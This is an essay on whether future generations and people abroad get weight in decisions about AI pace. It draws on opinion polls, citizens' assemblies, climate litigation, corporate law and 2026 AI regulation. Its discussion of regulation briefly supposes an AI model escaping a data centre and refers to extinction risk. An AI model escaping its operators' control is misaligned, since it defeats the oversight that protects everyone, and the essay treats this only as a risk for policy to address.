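The Journal's figure combines two things, so it could include someone who just doesn't want a data centre next door. Quinnipiac mentions slower development as a drawback in its question, but not the harm that might follow, such as a delayed cancer drug or a Chinese lead. In Anthropic's survey, someone who wanted a pause might still have picked three other measures first, which helps explain why its figure is so much lower.

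The answer options in a survey also affect its results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of what Americans think about AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Without the middle answer, both of the other figures would presumably be higher. Still, all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so the general direction doesn't depend on one pollster's wording.

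Opinion about AI varies a lot outside the United States. In Anthropic's interviews, Claude users in South America, Africa and much of Asia were more optimistic about AI than those in Europe or the United States. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, but only 16 percent of South Koreans were. These findings don't show how fast the rest of the world wants AI to advance, because people can be excited about AI and still want companies to build it more slowly. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach people who are richer and more urban than farmers.

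People may also lack information about the decisions that matter most. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans short stories about a fictional chatbot's failures. Participants widely recognized failures visible in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of those that began earlier, when a company collected data or decided to release a model. A poll can show that such people are worried, but not what they would think of a particular release decision after hearing the evidence.

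### A witness for the stag hunt

On September 23, 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed putting the question of how fast AI should be developed to a global citizens' assembly. Less than two weeks earlier, Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among chief executives won't stop the race, because each company fears its rivals and the US and Chinese governments fear each other.

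They compare this to the stag hunt, a game theory problem that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will go for the hare.

A made-up example illustrates how much trust this takes. Suppose a safe, shared slowdown is worth 10 to each AI company, racing ahead is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. A company should then slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that every rival will too. If it has four rivals and thinks each is 80 percent likely to slow down, the chance that all four will is only 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it should race. If it thinks each is 95 percent likely to, the chance rises to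 81 percent, and it should slow down.

Better assurance could therefore end the race without a world government. Landemore and Tang think such assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see inside their systems, which would help with verification. But the labs engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they use, so a rival lab has little reason to trust the results, and a rival government has even less. An assembly independent of labs and governments is meant to be the credible witness.

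The argument assumes that everyone prefers slowing down together to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 6, a company should race even if it were certain that all its rivals would slow down. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness can solve. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead isn't worth much if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. That's convincing for anyone who believes Hubinger's estimate, but a general who thinks the danger is small and the military advantage enormous would still see a prisoner's dilemma.

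It is also unclear whether companies could follow the assembly's advice. Austin reports that in September President Trump warned AI companies that slowing down could bring criminal and regulatory action against them. He softened his tone later that month, but a San Francisco company has more to fear from the US government than from an assembly whose advice it ignores.

### How to ask the whole world

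Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for having randomly chosen citizens govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Europe had already tried something similar across borders at the Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022, which had four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens each. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of such assemblies, counts ten European panels so far, with around 2,000 members. These panels are decent evidence that people who speak different languages can deliberate together, although the European Union already had interpreters, a budget and a parliament.

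By August 2026 Landemore thought there might be too little time to start with a global assembly, and suggested three stages. First, AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The chatbots would use the answers to draft a constitution for AI within months. Smaller groups would then discuss and correct the draft online. Finally, national and local assemblies would send their results to a global assembly, which could approve or replace the draft.

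The first stage would give much influence to the companies whose chatbots asked the questions and summarized the answers. Landemore acknowledges this, and cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The values expressed in the models' answers were often more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society on earth. The later stages are meant to correct such distortions, and would also give the farmer a first real opportunity to take part.

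The result wouldn't be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments have invoked for decades. She also hopes that those who refused to take part would lose access to joint research or supplies of chips, though somebody who controls the chips would have to agree. A text that takes decades to gain influence will come too late if the danger falls within ten years.

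A separate campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, is trying to involve the public in the United Nations' work on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to such talks. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and organizations in India, Uganda and elsewhere.

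The campaign published a white paper around the time of the UN meetings in Geneva in July 2026, and recommendations for the next Global Dialogue later that month. In September it held workshops on a toolkit that would let communities run their own assemblies. A village assembly could reach the farmer even if she doesn't own a computer. Her views would then have to pass from the village to the Dialogue, then to governments, and then to a company, and nobody is required to pass them on at any step.

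### Can a lottery pick good judges?

Critics doubt that ordinary people can decide such technical questions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* sensibly replies by separating four jobs. An assembly is well suited to deciding how much risk society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. It's badly suited to diagnosing a model's failures, which takes specialist knowledge and may involve dangerous information. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly can limit their powers in advance.

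When considering the pace of AI development, an assembly could decide that no company should impose more than a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. It would still need experts to judge whether a new model exceeds that limit. Their estimates differ by a factor of thousands, so in practice, choosing which experts to believe might matter more than choosing the limit.

Ireland's experience suggests that ordinary citizens can make competent recommendations on a difficult subject without becoming experts. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about abortion, which politicians had avoided for years. The members recommended a much more liberal law than many people expected, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters backed removing the constitutional ban. But abortion was a familiar subject with well-understood medical facts, whereas nobody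 has yet seen a superintelligence.

Assemblies are also slow. France's 150-member Citizens' Convention for Climate took about nine months to produce 149 proposals, and an AI company can release several models in that time. This is a good reason not to ask an assembly about each release. It's a weaker objection to asking for a general rule, such as the level of risk at which companies must stop, because companies could apply the rule to future models.

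Supporters think choosing members by lottery protects an assembly from capture. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemNext, argues in an interview with Stefanotti in *Citizens Assemblies* that members don't have to think about re-election or raise campaign money, so lobbyists have less to offer them. However, a sponsor can influence the result without lobbying anyone, because it usually picks the question, the speakers and the timing. An AI company could hold a fair assembly on how chatbots should discuss religion but never hold one on whether to train its next model.

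A sponsor can also ignore what the public recommends. Before the French convention met, President Emmanuel Macron promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He then rejected three of them, and his government weakened others. The convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken account of their proposals. Ireland's abortion assembly had more effect, mainly because voters made the final decision in a referendum, but no such vote exists for the whole world.

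The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes the focus on random selection, and on deliberation more generally, and recommends paying attention to enduring democratic publics instead. An assembly disbands after writing its report, so it can't punish anyone who ignores it, whereas a trade union or political party can keep applying pressure. A union or party could also take up an assembly's recommendations and campaign for them.

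People who haven't been born yet can't be chosen by lottery for an assembly. An assembly could appoint some members to speak for them, or ask everyone to imagine being born later, which has worked in some experiments and not in others. Future people may not always need separate representation, because a limit on extinction risk that protects people alive today protects them too. But the two groups' interests can diverge when safety means waiting longer for new medicines. In Anthropic's survey, 48 percent of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, so a fair assembly of living people might accept more risk than future people would.

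## Have courts given future people weight against states and companies?

Lawsuits are a good test of whether absent people have real weight, because an AI company can't lawfully ignore a court order the way it can ignore a poll or a citizens' assembly. Most of the relevant cases so far concern climate change, whose victims live all over the world and include people not yet born.

A claimant in such a case needs standing, which means having enough at stake for the court to hear her. She also has to prove causation, which is hard when thousands of companies have emitted the same gas. Finally, she has to ask for a remedy that a court can order and that would help.

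### A guardian for the river

The law professor Christopher Stone (1972) argued in *Should Trees Have Standing?* that forests and rivers, which can't speak for themselves, should have legal rights. He meant that a river could bring its own case, that the court would have to consider the injury to the river, and that the river would benefit from the remedy.

Suppose a factory does $10,000 of damage to a river each year, but the landowners downstream lose only $3,000 in total. If stopping the pollution would cost $5,000, the factory will prefer to pay the landowners and keep polluting, and none of that money has to go towards cleaning the river. The landowners may not sue, because a loss of about $100 each isn't worth a lawyer's fee.

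Similarly, the AI model in the earlier example has an expected loss of $8.3 trillion, but each person's share is only $1,000, which would pay for a few hours of a lawyer's time.

Stone proposed letting anyone worried about the river ask a court to appoint a guardian for it. The guardian, perhaps an environmental group, could inspect the river and sue in its name. Babies and corporations can't speak in court either, and other people already speak for them. Stone answered the objection that nobody knows what a river needs by saying it was easier to tell when a lawn needed water than to tell what the United States wanted. He admitted that overseeing the guardian would be difficult, and suggested giving the job to the attorney general, who already supervises charities.

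Stone also used the unborn as an example. In 1884 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, seemed to find it inconceivable that anyone could owe a legal duty to a person "not yet in being". By 1972 courts widely accepted suits over the negligent killing of a foetus. But in those cases the defendant had also injured the mother, whereas even the grandparents of a child born in 2090 may not have been born yet.

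In 1972, the US Supreme Court refused standing to the Sierra Club, a conservation group that was trying to stop a ski resort in California's Mineral King Valley. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, Justice Douglas cited Stone in a dissent arguing that the valley itself should be able to sue. The 2010 edition of Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* discusses the idea of a guardian for future generations.

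### Germany's carbon budget

The best-known climate victory for the young is *Neubauer*, a 2021 German case named after one of the people who brought it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains the decision. Germany's climate law required a 55 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 but contained very little about later years.

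Suppose a country can emit only 100 more units of carbon and still meet its climate target, and it now emits 10 a year. If it continues at that rate for nine years, it will have one year left to replace every petrol car and gas boiler. If it starts cutting steadily now, it can spread the change over 20 years.

The court held that Germany's constitution requires the country to become climate neutral. By allowing high emissions before 2030, the law would therefore force the government to restrict people's freedom severely afterwards. The complainants, some of them very young, would live through those restrictions. They could sue immediately, even though everyone else in Germany was in the same position, because the damage would be irreversible by the time they felt it.

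The judges told parliament to set out what would happen after 2030. *Intergenerational Justice as a Lever to Impact Climate Policies* notes that the government, facing an election, announced an immediate correction. It raised the 2030 target to 65 percent and moved the climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045.

The complainants' interests carried weight, but the complainants were living people. The Federal Constitutional Court stated that neither unborn persons nor future generations have fundamental rights they can assert now. The state has a duty to protect them, but nobody can bring a constitutional complaint in their name. The court also denied standing to two environmental groups that appeared as "advocates of nature", a role close to what Stone had in mind. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* describes what the court created as a duty to respect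 the rights of living generations in the future.

In practice, the court's reliance on living claimants may protect the unborn quite well for a while. A German who was 15 at the time of the ruling will be 84 in 2090, and she will want much the same climate as a child born that year. That reliance also let the court avoid the non-identity problem.

The complainants who lived in Bangladesh and Nepal did worse. The court agreed to hear them but didn't decide whether Germany owed them any protection, because it found that Germany would not have breached such a duty. They also couldn't use the argument about freedom, since German restrictions would never apply to them.

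### Other cases against states

| Case | Who brought it | Whose interests the judges protected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian Amazon, 2018 | 25 children and young adults | Living people, the unborn and the forest | Order to plan against deforestation |
| South Korea, 2024 | More than 250 people, many of them children | Mainly the living, later in their lives | Order to set targets for 2031 to 2049 |
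| *KlimaSeniorinnen*, 2024 | An association of older Swiss women | The living | Switzerland in breach of human rights |
| *Juliana*, United States, 2015 to 2025 | 21 young people and a guardian for future generations | Nobody's | Dismissed |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025 | Chile and Colombia | Present and future generations | Advisory opinion |
| International Court of Justice, 2025 | The UN General Assembly | Mainly the living, with future generations as a guide | Advisory opinion |

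Colombia's Supreme Court went furthest. It treated people not yet born as entitled to a decent environment, declared that the Amazon has rights, and gave the government months to agree on an "intergenerational pact" to protect it. A year later the claimants returned to court, saying that the government hadn't complied.

The Philippine Supreme Court set a precedent in 1993 when it let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of themselves and future generations. The case then went back to a lower court, where it lapsed without any logging licences being cancelled.

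South Korea's Constitutional Court reasoned much as Germany's had. It found that a gap in the country's climate targets would push the burden onto later years, and gave parliament until the end of February 2026 to fill the gap. One complainant was a 20-week-old foetus, nicknamed Woodpecker, when the case began in 2022. But the child was born before the ruling, so the case doesn't show that someone who will be born in 2090 could sue.

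In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the association's claim but not those of four individual members, who hadn't shown they were affected severely enough. It acknowledged that later generations would bear a growing burden, but said states' obligations under the human rights convention are to people now alive and within their jurisdiction. On the same day it rejected a case by six young Portuguese against 33 countries. The young people had not tried Portugal's own courts first, and the other 32 countries had no jurisdiction over them.

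The Swiss government has been slow to act. Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a committee of European ministers reviewed the country's progress for the third time and kept it under supervision. Switzerland must explain how it will meet its 2030 target and how it will monitor its climate policy after deciding not to create an independent climate council. Greenpeace supported the women's case, so it isn't neutral, but the continued supervision suggests that the ministers aren't satisfied either.

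*Juliana* came closest to Stone's proposal, because the climate scientist James Hansen sued as guardian for future generations alongside the young claimants. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that US policy had contributed to real injuries suffered by some of the young people. The court still dismissed the case, by two votes to one, because it thought courts had no power to order and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuels. It never decided whether Hansen could represent future generations. The Supreme Court declined to revive the case in March 2025.

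The two international courts issued advisory opinions rather than orders. The Inter-American Court said the right to a healthy climate protects both present and future generations. The International Court of Justice was more cautious. It said states must take future generations' interests into account, but it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing rules, not as a separate basis for a claim. It also said a state's duty to prevent climate harm includes regulating companies.

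The rulings most favorable to future people have so far had the least visible effect, although there are too few to prove a pattern, and even a ruling for living people has changed little in Switzerland. Where people live can matter more to a case than when they live. In January 2026 a Dutch court found the Netherlands' climate policy inadequate for residents of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the country. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*, reports that the government must draft binding national targets even while it appeals. The residents could win because Bonaire is Dutch, but the farmer abroad doesn't live in the same country as San Francisco.

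### Shell's missing number

Human rights law mainly binds governments, so people who sue companies usually rely on negligence or property law. The environmental group Milieudefensie did this in the Netherlands, where a court ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burned, by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030.

The judges allowed Milieudefensie to represent present and future generations of Dutch residents, but not people in other countries, even those alive today. They thought the interests of everyone on earth differed too much to combine in one case.

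In 2024 an appeal court overturned the order against Shell. It agreed that Shell had a duty to cut its emissions but couldn't settle on a precise percentage (Insurance Journal, 2026). It also thought that if Shell sold less fuel, other companies would sell more. Milieudefensie objects that a duty without a target isn't binding enough. I think that's right, because a company can claim to be meeting such a duty whatever it does, so the duty gives the people it protects little more than token weight.

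The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case in May 2026. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027, after an opinion from the court's Advocate General. Milieudefensie filed a second suit against Shell in April 2026 over plans to produce more gas, and a court has since allowed the group's case against the bank ING to proceed.

On June 25, 2026, a French court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for emissions from the oil and gas its customers burn, according to *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (Sarliève, 2026). An AI company could face a similar question about what people do with its models.

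### A real farmer abroad

Saúl Luciano Lliuya farms in the Peruvian Andes and owns a house below a glacial lake that could flood it. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company with no power stations in Peru. RWE had produced roughly 0.4 percent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, so he asked it to pay about that share of the cost of flood defences.

Eco-Business' *Questions over climate responsibility are no longer political. They are legal* described Lliuya's case as a defeat that left the wider legal fight open. In May 2025 a court in Hamm held that a large emitter can in principle be liable for its share of a danger to someone's property on the other side of the world, even before any damage occurs. But Lliuya lost because the court's experts put the chance of floodwater reaching his house at only about 1 percent over 30 years.

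Four residents of Pari, an Indonesian island that is losing land to the sea, have sued the Swiss cement company Holcim. They want compensation, help with flood defences and faster cuts in emissions. A court in Zug agreed in December 2025 to hear the case. Schellenberg Wittmer's *Climate case Asmania et al. v. Holcim* (2025) explains that the court will rule on the claims themselves only if this decision survives Holcim's appeal. In a statement quoted by TerraDaily, Holcim argued that "the courtroom is not the appropriate forum" for a global problem.

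American communities are also trying to make oil companies pay. *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026) describes a case that Boulder, Colorado, and two counties brought in 2018 seeking compensation from ExxonMobil and Suncor. In October 2026, the US Supreme Court was still considering whether state law allows such claims.

In 2023 ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court in London for permission to sue Shell's directors on the company's behalf for mismanaging climate risk. The court refused, because directors have to balance many considerations and judges shouldn't do it for them. The claim was that the directors had breached a duty to Shell, so even if ClientEarth had won, future people would have counted only to the extent that harming them was bad for the company.

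A court would show similar deference to Anthropic's directors if a shareholder accused them of neglecting humanity. Delaware law generally protects the directors of a public benefit corporation if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a sensible person could approve.

### The suits over black holes

Climate cases are an imperfect guide to AI because climate harm is gradual and scientists can already measure it. An AI catastrophe could be sudden, and experts disagree about whether it will happen. A closer precedent is the attempt to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, over fears that it would create black holes that could swallow the earth.

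A German woman took this fear to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected her complaint in 2010. The judges said that even if the feared harm was the destruction of the earth, she had to give a coherent account of how it could happen, and that a general distrust of physics wasn't enough. A US appeals court dismissed a similar suit the same year, holding that a speculative fear of future harm doesn't give anyone standing and that the US government didn't control the collider.

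Someone suing over AI would have much better evidence. The collider's own scientists said it was safe, whereas Anthropic has told investors that its technology could pose existential risks, and the head of its alignment research puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent. But American federal courts usually require a future harm to be "certainly impending", or at least a substantial risk, and a judge could decide that estimates this disputed are neither. (State courts set their own rules, and California's are looser.)

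### What could a court do before a catastrophe?

English courts can forbid something before it causes harm. If a neighbour starts digging under your garden wall, you can ask a court to stop them before it falls, but you have to show a strong probability of serious harm that money couldn't put right. Extinction is clearly that kind of harm, but a 10 percent chance of it might not count as a strong probability. A sensible judge might accept a lower probability when the harm is so much worse.

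Lliuya's case suggests that smaller chances can matter too. Hubinger's estimate implies a risk to Lliuya per decade at least 30 times the flood risk that the court in Hamm found too low. A hundredth of that estimate would be about 0.3 percent over 30 years, well below the flood risk. The judges could visit the lake and ask experts to model a flood, but nobody can inspect a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

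The German court's approach to uncertainty would help a claimant more. In *Neubauer*, it said that lawmakers must take account of even indications of serious or irreversible environmental damage, if they are sufficiently reliable. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor, it had accepted that the state could license a dangerous technology if the latest science practically ruled out a disaster. An AI company couldn't meet that test if its own senior staff thought extinction was a serious possibility. However, the first rule comes from the constitution's article on protecting the environment, and the second from a case about a nuclear licensing law. Both bind the state rather than the company, and German courts give lawmakers a lot of freedom to choose how to protect people.

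Causation might be easier to prove for AI than for carbon, since a single company's model could cause the whole catastrophe. But a company could use the argument that helped Shell on appeal and say that a rival would build the same model anyway. That argument is weaker if each company adds a separate danger. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing extinction. The total risk is about 4.9 percent, and stopping one company would reduce it to about 3.9 percent. But if the other four would speed up to take its customers, a court order stopping one might not reduce the risk at all.

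A judge can order a company not to release an AI model, but deciding when the company may release it is harder. Dutch judges couldn't determine the percentage by which Shell must cut its emissions, even though governments have agreed a global temperature target and scientists have calculated what it requires. AI has no such target, so a judge would have to invent an acceptable level of risk unless a safety statute set one.

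Courts can also be too slow. Lliuya's case took about ten years, as long as the period Hubinger's estimate covers. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but only for a claimant who already has a strong case.

No well-known lawsuit has asked a court to stop an AI company from building a model because it might kill everyone. Families who blame chatbots for suicides have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, but over deaths that have already happened. In 2025, activists from the group Stop AI, who faced criminal charges for blocking OpenAI's offices, said they would ask a jury to consider the danger of extinction as a defence. A jury that believed them could acquit them without requiring OpenAI to change anything. Euronews' *OpenAI wegen Klimaschäden vor UN-Menschenrechtsrat verklagt* (2026) reported in December 2026 on a complaint against OpenAI to the UN Human Rights Council, but that complaint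 is about climate damage, and the council can criticize a company but can't order it to do anything.

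## Should companies weigh everyone's interests, or should regulators?

Judges can't easily decide how much risk an AI company may impose on everyone, so it makes sense for a legislature or regulator to decide. Many economists and lawyers go further and think managers shouldn't weigh the public's interests at all. They think a company should pursue its owners' interests within rules made by a public authority, and the authority should weigh the interests of investors against those of people such as farmers abroad.

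### Two goals and no yardstick

The economist Michael Jensen made the best-known case for this view in a 2001 article on value maximization and stakeholder theory. He argued that nobody can maximize two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. A manager told to maximize both profit and market share will eventually have to trade one for the other, with no instructions on how much to give up. Jensen thought stakeholder theory made this worse by giving managers many parties to serve and no rule for making tradeoffs among them. The owners then can't hold her accountable, which was also Sternberg's complaint.

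Suppose an AI company's chief executive can release a model now and earn $10 billion, or spend a year making it safer and earn $6 billion. If his job is to serve investors, users and humanity, he can justify releasing it now by pointing to the investors and to patients who need new drugs, or justify waiting by pointing to the farmer, so the board has no standard for judging either choice wrong.

Jensen wanted managers to have a single goal, the long-run market value of the firm. They would still treat workers and customers well, because mistreating them lowers that value. But he recognized that some harms to people outside the firm don't affect its value, and he left those to governments. A risk of extinction is an extreme case of such a harm, so Jensen's theory depends on governments to protect people from it.

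His argument works best against vague instructions. A board could tell the chief executive to maximize profit minus $10 million for every expected death, which is a single goal that counts the farmer. It could also tell the executive to maximize profit without imposing more than a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, much as a builder maximizes profit within a fire code. Somebody still has to set the dollar amount or the limit, and an executive who owns shares in the company is a poor choice.

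### What the chief executives did next

In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement by their association, the Business Roundtable, committing to deliver value to all their stakeholders. Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita checked what happened afterwards.

In 2019, chief executives in the Business Roundtable signed a statement committing their companies to serve all stakeholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita asked each company who had approved the commitment. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had. Boards normally approve major changes of policy, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that most of the chief executives hadn't thought they were making one. In a later study of the companies' documents, they found that most of the governance guidelines still put shareholders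 first. Some shareholders had formally asked their companies how they would carry out the statement, and none of the companies accepted that it required any change.

With Kobi Kastiel, they also studied more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider stakeholders' interests. The companies' leaders negotiated gains for shareholders and often for themselves, but generally not protections for employees or anyone else.

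This is strong evidence that a promise to stakeholders changes little if nobody can enforce it. The sales are a harsh test, because executives often leave afterwards and may treat employees better in an ordinary year. The signatories also hadn't changed their legal structures, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic designed theirs to give their boards more freedom from shareholders.

A 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, predicts that those two will drift towards profit anyway because of "superstakeholders", people and firms other than traditional shareholders who have a large stake in a startup's future profits. They include employees paid in shares and the big technology companies that supply computing power. If that's right, taking power away from shareholders mostly transfers it to others who also want higher profits, and none of it reaches the farmer.

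### Who gave executives the authority?

In 1970 Milton Friedman argued that an executive who spends a company's money on social aims is in effect taxing its owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds, and that this is a job for elected governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a similar question about Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown, asking who should set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

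An executive who releases a dangerous model lacks a mandate too. Holding it back costs shareholders money, but they chose to invest. Releasing it could kill the farmer, who never agreed to the risk. The lack of a mandate is therefore a good argument for public rules, but it does little to justify releasing the model when there aren't any.

Friedman's division of labour also assumes that someone else can repair the damage a company does. *Amoral Drift* cites a reply by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who point out that it's cheaper not to burn coal than to clean the air afterwards. Nobody could reverse an extinction, so a regulator would have to prevent it, and would need the company's cooperation.

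### A company form that requires balancing

American law has a type of company for managers who want to weigh other people's interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. The second is close to the "is affected by" half of Freeman's definition and isn't limited to Americans or customers, so it seems to include the farmer.

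The next clause takes away most of what the farmer might gain. These provisions don't give directors a duty to any person because of that person's interests. Directors must weigh the farmer's interests, but they owe her no duty to do so.

Judges will also defer to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, and owning the company's shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict. When directors have no conflict, failing to balance the interests isn't normally bad faith or disloyalty, so the company's certificate can exempt them from paying damages for that failure.

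Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 cut the price of that stake from about $20 billion (2 percent of a company worth $1 trillion) to $2 million. A wealthy charity could now buy the shares and sue to protect the farmer's interests, though it would still have to overcome the judges' deference.

The law also requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has served its public benefit and the people it affects. The board chooses the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the report, though Anthropic has published one. Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second prospectus, presumably to give the public the information that investors get from the first.

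Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. Willison (2026) quotes its original purpose, which was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current wording, which includes "long-term benefit", is a little more promising for future people. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and smaller AI companies such as Thinking Machines Lab and Inflection AI are also public benefit corporations. Elon Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 but had dropped the status by May 2024. Google, Microsoft and Meta are ordinary corporations.

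The form is useful to directors who already care about the farmer, because it protects them from shareholders who don't want them to. It does little to change the behaviour of directors who don't care.

### Why regulators may fail too

Governments are slow to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei complains that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act on an issue. Regulators also can't just copy an existing standard, because there is little stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI's risks, as Ziosi and colleagues found.

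Companies also lobby. In 2025 investors and technology executives set up a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. New York's legislature passed its AI safety bill in June 2025 with a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation. After the governor negotiated changes, the maximum was $1 million. Lobbying may not fully explain the reduction, since the governor also wanted the law to resemble California's.

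Influence can also come through people's careers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out its AI law, discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another author went to the state office that receives companies' incident reports. Regulators need experts, but when the same few people can work for either regulators or companies, they have a reason not to antagonize either.

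Finally, governments answer to their own citizens. An American senator has no electoral reason to worry about the farmer or about someone who will first vote in 2108.

Companies have most of these faults too. The farmer has no vote in Anthropic's boardroom, and the child owns no shares. Companies' main advantage is speed, since a chief executive can decide to delay a release and do it the same day.

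### Commissioners for the unborn

Some governments have appointed an official to speak for people who can't vote yet. Under a 2015 law, public bodies in Wales must consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them and reviews their work. A body must publish its response to the commissioner's recommendations, but it can reject them if it explains why.

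The best-known sign of the commissioner's influence is the Welsh first minister Mark Drakeford's decision in June 2019 to reject a £1.4 billion motorway relief road around Newport. A planning inspector had recommended the road, but the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had argued against it. Drakeford cited cost as one reason, but he also gave more weight to environmental damage than the inspector had. Howe probably influenced the decision, though he might have rejected the road on cost alone.

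The effect elsewhere has been weaker. In 2025 the auditor general for Wales concluded that the law was making a difference but hadn't produced the intended change across the public sector. When parents tried to use the law to stop a school closure, a judge decided that a court wasn't the right place to enforce such broad duties.

Stronger offices haven't lasted. Israel's commissioner could demand information and delay bills to examine them, but parliament didn't fill the post when the first term ended in 2006. Hungary's commissioner could investigate private companies as well as public bodies, and ask them to stop damaging the environment. The office opened in 2008 and became a deputy's post under a general ombudsman in 2012. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but politicians have an obvious reason to prefer a commissioner whose advice they can ignore.

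An AI commissioner would need at least the Hungarian commissioner's powers over companies, and enough technical staff to use them. The Welsh commissioner's powers don't cover private companies in Wales or abroad.

### The rules at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the approach that gives *Trust but Verify* its title. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and the government checks their claims. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the company chooses how much risk the framework allows, so the law mainly holds it to its own promises. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

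New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The European Union's rules go further, since the European Commission can restrict a model or order it off the EU market. That power would work against a chatbot that helps people make weapons, but it would do little about a model that escapes from a data centre in Texas.

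| Rule | What it requires | Whom it protects | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Anyone, anywhere, at risk from a catastrophe that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people | The state's attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks, faster incident reports | Much the same people | The state's attorney general |
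| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly audits from 2028 | Much the same people | The state |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, with fines since August 2026 | Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, security | Mainly people in the EU | The European Commission |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | Everyone, in principle | Nobody |

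SB 53's threshold of 50 people doesn't depend on where they live, so the farmer counts towards it. But she can't make California's attorney general act, and none of these rules gives her a right to sue.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

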